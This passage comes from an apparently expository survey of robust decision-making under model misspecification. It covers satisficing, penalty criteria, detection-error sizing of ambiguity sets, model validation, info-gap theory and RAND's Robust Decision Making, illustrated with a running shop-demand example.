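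The planner can set a separate sensitivity for each part of the data, such as the traffic within each country, or let the optimisation set the sensitivities subject to a stated penalty. Many linear problems remain easy to solve with this method, but the planner now has to choose a normal range, a way of measuring distance from it, and at least one sensitivity or penalty.

### Choosing a target instead of a radius

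Robust satisficing starts from a cost that the planner would find acceptable. (To satisfice is to settle for a result that is good enough.) In the version that Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, developed, the planner sets a target τ and finds the decision x with the smallest k for which

E_P[cost(x)] ≤ τ + k × d(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

Here P̂ is the recorded distribution, d is usually the Wasserstein distance, and E_P means the average under P. The expected cost meets the target if the records are exactly right, and otherwise exceeds it by at most k for each unit of distance between the true distribution and P̂. The planner usually sets τ a few percent above the lowest average cost achievable under P̂. In info-gap theory, the planner also starts from a target, but measures how wrong the estimate can be before the decision misses it.

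The method also works with single values. Suppose demand could be anything from 60 to 140, the best estimate is 100, and the owner is content with a cost of 12 if that estimate is right. Orders from 97 to 112 meet the target. Of these, 112 has the smallest k, which is 2.5, so that

cost ≤ 12 + 2.5 × (distance of demand from 100).

When demand was 130, the robust bound of 32 failed. The new guarantee allows a cost of up to 87, and the actual cost is 72.

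Long and colleagues compared satisficing with DRO on a portfolio problem and a lot-sizing problem, which involves deciding how much stock to place at each point of a network. The satisficing solutions did better on new data by a variety of measures. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) makes the stronger claim that the satisficing solutions from different targets dominated the DRO solutions from different radii. It also cites tests on well-known prediction datasets, where satisficing generally did better when both methods used cross-validation to choose their setting. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, found that satisficing was less sensitive than DRO to the choice of setting and beat ordinary training when samples were small or the population changed.

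However, Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call satisficing a robust method in disguise. In the shop example, the target of 12 leads to an order of 112, as does the interval from 80 to 120. A target of 24 leads to an order of 124, as does the interval from 60 to 140. They prove that at least one satisficing solution is also a robust solution for some radius whenever the decision and the uncertain quantity range over closed, bounded, convex sets and the cost is convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain quantity. The shop's cost is convex in demand, so the theorem does not cover this example, although the match is exact. When the uncertain quantity is a distribution, the expected cost is linear in it, so the concavity condition always holds.

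In the paper's own example, a company places a hub to minimise the average squared distance to its customers. A target 4% above the lowest predicted cost gives the same location as a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1. It is therefore hard to see how one family could dominate the other in problems that meet the theorem's conditions. The reported gains may come from problems outside those conditions, from different approximations, or from the fact that a target is easier to set well. Being easier to set would still be valuable in practice, because most managers could judge whether a 4% higher cost is acceptable, while few could interpret a radius of 0.1.

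Satisficing can also fail to produce any decision, because it requires the worst-case cost to grow at most in proportion to distance. In the hub problem, the squared distance grows faster than that, so no finite k would satisfy the condition if customers could be arbitrarily far away.

The guarantee holds however far the truth is from the records, but the owner needs that distance to calculate the bound. For that distance, Li and colleagues use the radius of a Wasserstein ball that contains the true distribution with high probability. The bound therefore has the same weakness as a covering ball when there are many uncertain quantities. If the population changes after the data are collected, the bound needs another term proportional to the size of the change.

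### Structured and unstructured models

Economists arrived at a similar penalty by asking how someone should choose when every model they have is a simplification. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use "structured models" to mean the models a decision-maker has reasons to propose, such as the existing climate models for a government choosing a climate policy. All other probability distributions are "unstructured models". They have no scientific motivation, and the decision-maker considers them only because the structured models could be wrong.

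Let Q be the set of structured models, u the utility of the outcome, and c(p, q) a penalty that is zero only when p and q are the same. The value of an option is

min over p of { E_p[u] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

The outer minimum covers every probability distribution p. For each p, the inner minimum finds the closest structured model and adds a penalty for the distance between them. A distribution far from all the structured models may give a very low expected utility, but its large penalty may keep it from determining the minimum. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest value.

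If the penalty is infinite for every distribution outside Q, unstructured models have no effect on the decision, and the value is the lowest expected utility over Q. This is the max-min rule of Wald and of Gilboa and Schmeidler. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret it as neutrality towards misspecification. Someone who follows it may know that all the structured models could be wrong, but does not act on that concern.

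For example, suppose a bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, utility equals money, and the structured models put the chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.6. Max-min values the bet at 0.40. Now let the penalty be λ times the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of p from q. The value then has a simple formula that uses only the structured models:

min over q in Q of −λ ln( E_q[e^(−u/λ)] ).

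With a weight λ of 1, the minimum is at q = 0.4, and the value is

−ln(0.4 × e^(−1) + 0.6) ≈ 0.29.

Under the distribution behind this value, the chance of winning is about 0.197, far lower than under any of the structured models. The penalty is 0.095, and the two add up to 0.29. An even lower chance of winning would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the expected payoff.

| Weight λ | Value of the bet |
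|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| Infinite | 0.40 |

When Q contains a single model, this is the multiplier criterion that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics from control theory. A different penalty, based on squared differences in probabilities, gives the mean utility minus 1/(2λ) times the variance, as long as payoffs do not vary too much. With λ at 1, the bet is then worth 0.28. For a single model, this second penalty leads to the same kind of trade-off between mean and variability that Gotoh, Kim and Lim use to size a divergence ball.

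### What the axioms require

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two rankings of the options. The first is the decision-maker's genuine preference, which may leave some pairs unranked because the structured models disagree about them. The second determines actual choices, so it has to rank every pair. Two conditions connect them:

- Consistency: if the genuine preference ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the choice.
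- Caution: the decision-maker takes a sure outcome over an uncertain option unless the genuine preference supports the uncertain one.

Three further conditions give the structured models their special status. If two options are certain to have the same result under every structured model, the decision-maker is indifferent between them. If one option is better than another under each structured model taken separately, after allowing for doubts about that model, it is better overall. Removing models from Q never overturns a genuine preference that the full set supported. Together with some technical conditions, these hold exactly when choices follow the criterion for some utility and penalty.

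The criterion differs importantly from Gilboa and Schmeidler's because it can violate certainty-independence, their axiom about mixing options with a sure outcome. With a weight of 1, the decision-maker prefers a sure 0.30 to the bet, which is worth 0.29. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether she receives her chosen option or nothing. The sure payment is then worth 0.15 and the bet 0.17, so she prefers the bet. Halving the stakes halves the potential harm from a wrong model but leaves the penalties unchanged, so she worries less about misspecification.

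A max-min decision-maker prefers the bet both times, at 0.40 against 0.30 and at 0.20 against 0.15. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, under their other axioms, a decision-maker who satisfies certainty-independence must use max-min. They instead assume a weaker condition, under which, if two options are mixed with a sure outcome in fixed proportions, replacing that outcome with another sure outcome does not change the ranking.

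Whether this is reasonable depends on how one sees caution. It seems sensible to worry more about a model's flaws when more money depends on it. But someone who splits one large decision into many small ones could take risks that they would refuse if they were offered together.

The decision-maker still relies on the structured models to some extent. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, for relative entropy and similar penalties, if every structured model makes one event at least as likely as another, she likes a bet on the first event at least as much as a bet on the second with the same prizes. For more complicated options, she may reject one that every structured model favours. For example, she prefers a sure 0.30 to the bet, even though the bet has a higher expected payoff under every model in Q.

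The theory needs an account of what a "correct" model is, since the decision-maker may never learn which model that is. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, suggests one that refers only to the decision-maker's own beliefs. She faces ambiguity if she accepts that, with enough relevant information, her beliefs would settle on some member of Q, and she worries about misspecification if she does not. On this reading, "the truth lies outside the set" means that she is not committed to her own models. That may suit a theory of preferences, but an engineer designing a beam needs the set to contain the actual load.

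Formenti also applies the criterion to players who repeatedly face one another and see only part of what the others do. More informative feedback narrows the range of stable outcomes, but greater aversion to uncertainty does not always widen it.

### Do people separate the two worries?

The distinction between ambiguity and misspecification would matter less if people treated them alike. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), Ilke Aydogan, Loïc Berger, Valentina Bosetti and Ning Liu tested whether they do. The first layer is risk, where the probabilities are known. The second is ambiguity, where the correct model is on a known list. The third is misspecification, where the correct model might not be on the list.

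They designed choices that isolate each layer and measured attitudes to each in three groups of participants. Participants behaved differently towards the three layers, so a theory with a single attitude to all unknown probabilities is incomplete. The result supports the criterion as a description of behaviour but does not show that people ought to choose this way. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues present their theory as advice for decision-makers rather than a description of how people behave.

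### Estimating with a model that may be wrong

Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, apply the same ideas to statistics. A researcher wants to estimate a quantity θ, and the model gives a distribution Q_θ of the data for each possible θ. The researcher judges an estimator by

V = max over θ and P of { expected loss under P − c_θ(P) },

where c_θ(P) penalises data distributions P that differ from Q_θ. The sign is reversed because the researcher minimises a loss, whereas the decision-maker above maximised utility. It follows directly that

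expected loss under P ≤ V + c_θ(P) for every θ and P.

An estimator with a small V also limits the expected loss even when the model is wrong, but the bound loosens as the model gets further from the truth.

The running example is a medical or social trial that compares people who receive a treatment with people who do not. The participants may differ from the population the researcher cares about. Early participants may recruit their friends, so that outcomes are related. Staff may give the treatment to those who seem worst off instead of assigning it at random. In each case the model of the data is wrong, but the average effect in the population is still well defined, as the theory requires. The theory therefore fits causal effects better than the parameters of an assumed utility function, which may have no true value if the function is wrong.

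The researcher may also trust part of the model. Andrews and colleagues therefore combine a relative-entropy penalty with constraints on chosen features of the data, such as averages. For squared errors and large samples, they find that maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the data most probable, is still optimal if the researcher imposes no such constraints or constrains only the mean of the chosen averages. If the researcher also constrains higher moments of those averages, such as their variance, the best estimator adds a linear correction to the maximum likelihood estimate.

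So a researcher can take misspecification seriously and still use the standard estimator. Economists often write down a full model and then, because they distrust it, estimate it from only a few features of the data. Andrews and colleagues conclude that this wastes information unless the researcher is extremely averse to misspecification.

Any correction needed depends on the weight of the penalty. Researchers may find this weight hard to state, so Andrews and colleagues look for rules that do fairly well across a range of weights. In problems with one parameter and one constraint, two simple types of rule did this nearly as well as far more flexible ones.

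### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

The standard guarantees for a learner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule usually hold only if the true model is among its hypotheses. This condition is hard to meet when the world is more complicated than anything the learner can represent, especially when the learner is part of that world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to address this problem in the theory of AI alignment.

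In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. A hypothesis can therefore describe one regularity and leave everything else open. For example, a hypothesis might contain every distribution in which every second digit of a sequence is zero, with no constraint on the other digits. The learner does not need to model those other digits, even if they follow a pattern too complex for it to represent.

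The learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility. If one of its sets contains the true distribution and the problem is learnable, the learner should eventually do about as well as the worst case for that set allows. The guarantee still requires the set to contain the true distribution, but a set that specifies only one regularity is much easier to get right than a full model. However, a set that specifies little gives a weak guarantee.

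A worst-case planner who learns only by updating each distribution in the set may later want to abandon a plan that was best at the start, because the worst distribution has changed. Kosoy and Appel keep later choices consistent with the original plan by also tracking the utility the policy would have earned in histories that did not occur.

Infra-Bayesianism uses imprecise hypotheses from the beginning, whereas the penalty criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues starts with precise models and adds a penalty for leaving them. For the shop, a hypothesis might specify only that demand on market days is between 120 and 140. The owner could use it to plan for market days without modelling the rest of the week.

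### Does a penalty only move the problem?

Supporters of satisficing present it as a way to avoid calibrating a set. In *From Optimization to Satisficing*, for example, Ma, Long and Lu (2026) study a seller who is unsure how much buyers would pay, and object that robust methods rely on a precisely specified ambiguity set. A sceptic could reply that the user still has to choose the penalty's weight and distance measure, and may know no more about those than about the radius of a set.

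The reply is right about the weight. The weight of 1 that reduced the value of the bet from 0.40 to 0.29 has meaning only relative to the size of the prize. If the prize were 100 and the weight stayed at 1, the bet would be worth about 0.51, compared with 40 under max-min. The decision-maker would have to raise the weight to 100 to keep the same attitude. A weight that is too low has the same effect as a set that is too large. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that allowing for too many kinds of misspecification may leave little of value to say about the decision.

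The distance matters at least as much. Like a Kullback–Leibler ball, a relative-entropy penalty of any weight gives no protection against outcomes that all the models rule out, such as demand of 130 when the shop's models allow only the recorded levels. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues trace this to one of their axioms, which concerns options that are identical under all the structured models. Dropping that axiom permits distances without this restriction.

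The Wasserstein distance allows new outcomes but can leave the planner with no basis for choosing. If the shop's demand has no upper limit, k is 4 for every order that meets the target, so satisficing ranks those orders equally. Similarly, changing the radius of a Wasserstein ball did not change the order.

But a penalty does change the guarantee. An ordinary robust bound gives no limit on cost once the truth leaves the set, whereas a penalty gives a limit that grows with the error. A poor target or weight makes the guarantee looser, but it still holds wherever the distance is finite. The owner does not need a new method to get such a limit. The order of 112 costs at most 12 + 2.5 × (distance of demand from 100) whether the owner found it by satisficing or from the interval from 80 to 120. Anyone with a robust decision can calculate how fast its cost grows outside the set and report that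 along with the bound.

A planner can also make the choice less arbitrary by setting the weight so that the worst-case distribution would be hard to tell from the model with the available data. Kurtz and van Parys instead look for a decision that does reasonably well at every radius. Their approach is meant for machine-learning predictions, which are often accurate but have provable error limits too large to be useful. For each radius γ, they compare a decision's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost that a planner who knew γ could achieve. They then choose the decision whose largest gap across all radii is smallest, or let the permitted gap grow with γ at a rate the planner sets.

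If the owner knew that demand was within γ of 100, the best order would be 100 + 0.6γ, with a worst-case cost of 1.6γ. If the owner knows only that γ is between 0 and 40, ordering 119.2 keeps the worst-case cost within 19.2 of that figure for every γ in the range. The gap reaches 19.2 when γ is 0, meaning the estimate is exactly right, and again when γ is 40. The order of 112 has a gap of 48 when γ is 40.

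In their experiments, Kurtz and van Parys report a better trade-off between average and worst-case results than the standard methods give. The owner no longer has to pick one radius, but the order still depends on the largest one. If γ could be as high as 80, the order would rise to 138.4 and the gap would double.

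## Checking a set against data

An owner who caps γ at 40 assumes that demand will stay between 60 and 140, and can check this against demand in later months. The owner can test coverage by counting the outcomes that fall outside the set, and test the guarantee by counting how often the cost exceeds the robust bound.

### Counting misses in fresh data

For a set of values, the bound fails no more often than coverage does, and may fail much less often. The van's ball of radius 3.03, for example, can protect the load even when it never contains the list of label errors, so an owner who looked only at coverage would reject a set that works. But a good record on the bound is evidence only about the decision in use, while good coverage supports any decision based on the same set.

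An ambiguity set needs a different test, because no single month lies inside or outside a set of distributions. The owner has to average the cost over many months and allow for chance. For the ball of radius 5 around the shop's records, the bound on the average cost of ordering 120 is 40. Under the distribution at the edge of the ball, where the average cost is exactly 40, the average over 40 months has a standard error of about 4, so only an average above about 46 would be good evidence that the bound is wrong.

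For a set of values, a run of 299 independent cases without a miss supports coverage of at least 99% with 95% confidence. If the true coverage is 99%, the chance of no miss in n cases is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A set with lower coverage would be even less likely to produce such a run.

| Coverage to support with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
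|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A shop can collect 299 cases in under a year with daily records, but needs almost 25 years with monthly ones. Forty months without a miss support coverage of only about 93%. The test is also hard to pass. A set with exactly 99% coverage has a 95% chance of at least one miss in 299 cases, and even a set with 99.9% coverage has a 26% chance. The owner must choose the number of cases and the permitted misses in advance, because someone who plans for 299 cases, sees a miss and then continues to 473 has had two chances to pass.

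The cases also have to resemble those in which the planner will use the set. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), a guide for engineers who build models from measurements, recommends validation tests that cover the full domain of interest. If market days are 5% of all days, 299 days include about 15 of them. Even with no misses, those 15 support coverage of only 82% on market days. The guide also advises fitting the same model to several separate experiments and comparing the variation in the estimates with the variation the theory predicts. When the form of the model is wrong, the estimates usually vary more than predicted, so the theoretical bounds are too narrow.

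All these calculations require data that played no part in choosing the set. Suppose the owner uses the highest of 40 recorded demands as the upper end of an interval. None of the 40 can exceed it, whatever the true distribution is, so checking the interval against them is pointless. Cases held out for conformal calibration are also unsuitable for this check, because they determine the size of the set.

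A test sample also becomes less reliable when it is reused to test many sets. Suppose the owner tries 20 sets on the same 299 cases, and each has coverage just below 99%. Each set then has a nearly 5% chance of passing with no misses. If the sets' misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The owner therefore needs a fresh sample to test the set that passed.

### Could the set have produced the record?

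Counting misses requires outcomes that the planner can observe. In robust control, which designs controllers for machines whose behaviour is only partly known, the set often describes how a machine might respond to its inputs. Engineers can measure the inputs and outputs, but not the response itself. *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) therefore tests whether any member of the set could have produced the measurements. Its model combines a nominal response with two unknowns of limited size, a noise signal and a perturbation that alters the response. The test is whether some noise signal and perturbation within those limits together reproduce the measurements exactly.

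The shop's owner could use the same idea to check a model of how demand depends on price. Suppose the model is

demand = 100 − b × (price change) + noise,

where b is a fixed number between 1 and 3 and the noise is at most 5 units either way. In one month the owner raises the price by 10 and demand is 72. This is possible if b is at least 2.3. In another month the owner cuts the price by 10 and demand is 115, which is possible if b is at most 2. The model can explain either month alone, but no value of b explains both, so the two records refute it.

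The records rule out the set but do not show which assumption is wrong. They would fit if the noise could reach 6.5 units, or if customers responded more strongly to price rises than to price cuts. Smith and Doyle note that engineers face the same ambiguity, because noise alone or perturbations alone could account for the mismatch. In practice, engineers run many experiments to tell the two apart.

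If some member of the set fits the record, the set passes the test but could still fail the next experiment. Smith and Doyle therefore call "validation" a misleading term, and an earlier version of the work, *Model Invalidation* (1989), has the more accurate title. A large set also passes easily. A noise limit of 50 would have fit both of the shop's months and almost any others, so the test can detect a set that is too small but not one that is too large.

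Smith and Doyle's method finds the smallest noise and perturbation that would explain a record. For many models, this is a quadratic optimisation problem. Engineers can repeat the calculation while a machine is running. A gradual rise in the size required may indicate wear, and a sudden jump may indicate a fault. The method needs measurements broken down by frequency, but *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) develops tests that use the sequence of measurements directly.

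*Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) calculates both the smallest uncertainty that could explain a record and the largest that the record suggests. In the shop, the smallest noise limit that fits is 6.5 units. But if b could be anything from 1 to 3, the noise in one of the months could have been as large as 18 units. More data can raise the smallest limit but never lower it, because a limit that explains the longer record also explains the shorter one. Hühnerbein and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to speak of identifying the true uncertainty from data, however much data there is.

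### Models that would be hard to tell apart

A strict yes-or-no test does not work for many probability models. A normal distribution, for example, gives some probability to every range of values, so no record can rule it out. We can instead ask how often someone with a limited record would mistake one model for another. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) use this error rate to decide how much misspecification a cautious decision-maker should fear.

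The detection error probability measures how often a statistician would pick the wrong model after seeing the record. The statistician initially considers the nominal and worst-case models equally likely, then picks whichever makes the record more probable. The detection error probability is the average of the rate at which they pick the worst case when the nominal model is true and the rate at which they pick the nominal model when the worst case is true. A value of 50% means the record doesn't help tell the models apart, and a value near zero means they are easy to tell apart.

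Suppose the observations are independent and normal with variance 1, and their mean is 0 under one model and d under the other. The statistician picks the second model when the average of the N observations is above d/2. This average has a standard deviation of 1/√N, so each kind of error has probability

Φ(−d√N / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this to be 10%, d√N/2 must be 1.28, which gives d = 2.56/√N. With 200 observations, the means can be about 0.18 apart. With four times as much data, the permitted gap would be half as large. If the shop's demand were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 14, then 40 months of records and a 10% error rate would allow an average demand of about 94 to 106.

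For more complicated models the exact error is hard to calculate. Let L be the probability of the record under the worst-case model divided by its probability under the nominal one. The detection error is half the average of min(L, 1) under the nominal model. Since min(L, 1) is never larger than √L, half the average of √L is an upper bound. In the normal example, this gives

detection error ≤ ½ × exp(−N d² / 8).

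When d is 0.18 and there are 200 observations, the bound is 22%, about twice the true error, so a planner who relies on it may allow too large a set. Simulation avoids this overestimate. In *Methods for Robust Control*, Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström (2006) simulate many records from each model and count how often the wrong model has the higher likelihood.

To size a set this way, the planner chooses a target error rate and a trial value for the radius or penalty weight. The planner then solves the robust problem, finds the worst-case model, and calculates its detection error, repeating these steps with adjusted values until the error meets the target.

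Anderson and colleagues applied the method to the high average return on shares, only a small part of which is explained by ordinary risk aversion. In their models, investors who fear a downward shift in the average of economic shocks demand extra return for holding risky assets. A shift of 0.18 standard deviations adds 0.18 to the return they demand per unit of risk. US data imply a total of about 0.25 a quarter. A shift of 0.18 has a detection error of about 10% over 200 quarters, so investors could reasonably fear it, and that fear could explain a substantial part of the return. A shift of 0.40 could explain all of it, but its detection error is only 0.2%, so investors with 50 years of data should have ruled it out.

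Protection of this kind can greatly increase losses. Dennis and colleagues studied a central bank that sets interest rates using a model it doubts. They chose the penalty weight to give a detection error of 20% over 200 periods. If the bank sets policy after seeing the current shocks to the economy, its robust policy produces a loss 49% higher than the ordinary best policy when the model is correct, and 56% higher in the worst case. If it sets policy before seeing the shocks, the same error rate leads to increases of only 2.1% and 21%. A planner can therefore learn little from a target error rate about how much robustness will increase the loss.

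In *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*, Hansen and Sargent (2016) state the size of a set as a half-life, the number of extra observations that would halve the bound on the detection error. A shorter half-life allows worst cases that are easier to detect, so the set is larger. In one of their models of US consumption, average growth is about 0.50% a quarter. The worst-case model lowers this to 0.22% with a half-life of 120 quarters and to 0.07% with a half-life of 60 quarters. They advise caution in interpreting half-lives because the error does not shrink at a constant rate.

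### Stating the test in advance

Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object that this procedure fixes the size of the set only after solving a particular problem, so each new problem needs a new size. They define the set first. It contains models that a future test could not reliably distinguish from the nominal one, where the planner states the length of the test. If the test may wrongly reject the nominal model 5% of the time, and must detect an alternative 80% of the time to count as reliable, the largest permitted shift in the average is

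k = 2.48 / √T,

measured in standard deviations of one year's return. The horizon T is the number of years over which the planner expects the basic form of the model to stay the same. The shift can vary over time and depend on past events. Balter and Pelsser prove that if it never exceeds k in either direction, the test still cannot detect the alternative more than 80% of the time.

They apply this to an investor who divides money between shares and a bank account. With an expected extra return of m on shares, volatility σ and risk aversion γ (a different quantity from the limit on demand errors), the robust share of wealth in shares is

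(m − kσ) / (γσ²),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose shares return 8% on average with a volatility of 16%, the bank pays 2%, and risk aversion is 3. An investor who trusts the model puts 78% in shares. With a horizon of 200 years the robust figure is 42%, and with 100 years it is 26.5%. By the same formula, any horizon shorter than about 44 years leads to no shares at all.

Stating the test clearly makes the size of the set easier to criticise than an abstract penalty weight. Balter and Pelsser calculate that Maenhout's 2004 explanation of US share returns implied a horizon of about 122 years. Few people would expect a model of the stock market to keep its form for that long. But a more believable horizon of 20 years leads to a portfolio that few investors would accept, so the test alone does not settle how large the set should be.

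### Hard to detect is not the same as likely

A model that is hard to rule out is not necessarily likely. Over 200 observations, a shift of 0.18 is equally hard to detect in the harmful and helpful directions. The robust planner acts on the harmful shift because of its consequences, not because the evidence favours it.

Models that are hard to detect can also be harmful. The jumps in demand to 2,000, which occur one month in a thousand, add more than a third to the average cost of ordering 120. Yet with 40 months of records, the detection error between a model with these jumps and one without them is 48%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. No relative-entropy set around the model without jumps would include the model with them.

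Anderson and colleagues accept that their test is too simple. It compares only two models, treats them as equally likely, and forces a choice after a fixed amount of data. They use it to limit how much misspecification it is reasonable to fear, and leave the robust optimisation to work out the harm. This answers the worry about harm well, because a cautious planner most needs to consider errors that are damaging and hard to notice, but it does not answer the worry about likelihood. For that, Hansen and Sargent quote the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its least favourable distribution is reasonable given what you believe. A planner can follow this advice by examining the worst-case model directly. It is easier to judge whether consumption might grow by only 0.07% a quarter in the long run than to judge a half-life of 60 quarters.

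### What the records leave out

A record may be too short to contain the event that matters. Even a 299-month record has a 74% chance of containing none of these jumps, and a record would need to cover about 250 years to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Past data also cannot reveal future changes, so Balter and Pelsser do not use past data to choose the size of their set. But the horizon T is still an assumption, because past data cannot show how long present conditions will last. Repeating a test as new data arrive can reveal a change, but only after it has begun to affect the results.

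The planner's own decisions can also hide an error. Suppose the shop records its sales but not the customers who leave empty-handed. True demand is sometimes 120, but a shop that orders 112 never records more than 112. If the owner builds the next interval from these sales, it runs from 80 to 112 and the robust order falls to 105.6. The next interval ends at 105.6, which lowers the order to about 100.5, and further repetition moves it towards 80. The recorded sales always fall inside the current interval, so more sales data would never reveal the error. The recorded costs don't reveal it either, because they leave out the lost sales.

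Economists call the end point of such a process a self-confirming equilibrium, an idea introduced by Battigalli in 1987 and independently by Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. Each person's action is the best one given their beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything the person observes. The beliefs can still be wrong about what the person would have observed after a different action. If the shop always orders 80 and always sells 80, the belief that demand is exactly 80 fits its records even if demand is often higher. Hansen and Sargent note that even an infinite record would not correct this kind of mistake, so its detection error never shrinks.

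According to Formenti's thesis from August 2026, the beliefs that can persist under a given action are all the distributions that predict the same observations as the truth. If a shop orders 112, these include every distribution of demand that matches the true one below 112, however it spreads the remaining probability above that level. Formenti then considers players who also fear that their models are misspecified. In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best response to correct beliefs. But a player who fears misspecification may doubt even a correct belief and prefer a more cautious action, so a Nash equilibrium need not be self-confirming for such players.

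Control engineers have a similar problem when a machine's inputs have varied too little. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the set of all models that fit every recorded step, and notes that this set can be unbounded even when the uncertainty in particular directions is limited. If the shop never changes its price and has no prior limit on b, every value of b fits its records. The owner can still bound demand at the current price, but not at any other price.

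Caution can also keep an error from being discovered. An owner who stays out of a market because the uncertainty set allows for very few customers will never find out how many would have come, and so will have no data to show whether the set was far too pessimistic.

The planner has to observe something new to find such errors. Formenti's result that better feedback narrows the range of stable outcomes supports this. The shop's owner could order 150 in a few randomly chosen months, at a cost of 50 whenever demand turns out to be 100. Recording how many customers leave without what they came for would be cheaper.

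## Choosing a set with little or no data

Suppose the shop's owner wants to stock a product that nobody nearby has sold before. The estimate of 100 is now a guess. An interval can still contain or miss the eventual demand, but the owner cannot calculate its coverage without sales records or an assumed distribution, and has neither.

Without coverage, "well specified" has to mean something weaker. The set could include everything that nobody can rule out, but such a set is often too large to be useful. The alternative is to leave the size of the set open and work out how large an error each decision could withstand, or under what conditions it would fail.

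### How wrong the estimate can be

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for this situation. The planner starts with an estimate and the worst result that would be acceptable. Around the estimate is a family of nested sets, one for each size of error α, and usually α has no upper limit. The robustness of a decision x is

the largest α for which cost(x, u) ≤ limit for every u within α of the estimate.

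The planner chooses the decision with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the owner can afford a cost of 40, which is the cost of 40 unsold units or a shortage of 10. An order of q then stays within the limit when demand is between q − 40 and q + 10. If the owner orders 100, the cost stays within the limit as long as the demand estimate of 100 is off by no more than 10. Ordering 112 raises that margin to 22. The best order is 115, which stays within the limit for demand from 75 to 125, an error of 25 in either direction.

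Robust optimisation over the interval from 75 to 125 also gives an order of 115, with a bound of 40. With info-gap, the owner supplies the cost and calculates the radius, instead of the reverse. Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that an observer could always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice over a suitable set, but argues that the two rules can still lead a decision-maker to different choices.

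For example, suppose the supplier sells only packs of 100 or 112, and the owner believes the estimate could be wrong by up to 20. As before, the worst-case rule favours 112 over that range. But if the owner cannot afford more than 14, Ben-Haim's info-gap theory favours 100, because it stays within that limit for errors of up to 3.5, compared with 2 for the larger pack. Neither pack stays within the limit for all errors up to 20. Choosing 100 makes sense if small errors are more likely than large ones. If demand were equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, each pack would meet the limit 44% of the time, but the smaller one could exceed it by more.

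The answer also depends on how the owner measures error. If the owner measures it as a ratio, so that half the estimate is as far off as double the estimate, the most robust order is about 118.

### The dispute over local robustness

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich is the most persistent critic of info-gap decision theory. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, objects to measuring robustness against severe uncertainty by a radius of stability, the distance from an estimate to the nearest point of failure. This test is local because it examines only the area around an estimate that may be far from the truth. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, concludes that the theory cannot, even in principle, deal with the kind of uncertainty it is meant for.

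In the shop, an order of 115 costs 100 if demand turns out to be 140, and its robustness of 25 does not measure how bad that failure would be. The choice of order is also only as good as the estimate of demand. Every order of at least 40 units meets the cost limit over a band of demand exactly 50 units wide, so none is acceptable over more of the possible range than any other. The theory selects the order whose band is centred on the estimate. With an estimate of 140, the order would have been 155.

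In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) rejects this criticism. He argues that when nobody knows the largest possible error, it is useful to know how much error a decision can tolerate. If that tolerance is large, the planner can be confident over a wide range, and if it is small, only near the estimate. In his view, starting from an estimate does not make the theory local. He adds that a worst-case analysis requires a meaningful worst case, which the planner may be unable to identify.

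The reply is right that the order of 115 has a robustness of 25 and that this is useful to know. But the owner still has to decide whether 25 is enough, which takes some knowledge of how wrong the estimate could be, and the owner lacks that knowledge. Ben-Haim calls this kind of decision a value judgement and says the theory supports such judgements but does not replace them.

Another defence he offers is that, under certain conditions, the most robust decision is also the one most likely to succeed, even if the planner cannot calculate how likely that is. The shop meets these conditions if the distribution of demand is symmetric with a single peak at 100. A band 50 units wide is then most likely to contain demand when it is centred on 100, however spread out demand is. An owner who knows the peak can therefore choose the order most likely to succeed without knowing the spread. But if the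 peak is at 140, that order is 155, and the owner cannot detect the error from the calculation.

### Simulating a plan until it fails

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method for testing plans against many possible futures, including ones far from the estimate. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in a 2003 book. Analysts start with a proposed plan and a computer model of its consequences. They run the model for hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities, and record where the plan fails. They then use a search algorithm to look for a simple description of the conditions in which it fails, such as "low rainfall and fast population growth". The planners revise the plan to deal with those conditions and repeat the process. Finally,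 they compare what each version costs and where it remains vulnerable.

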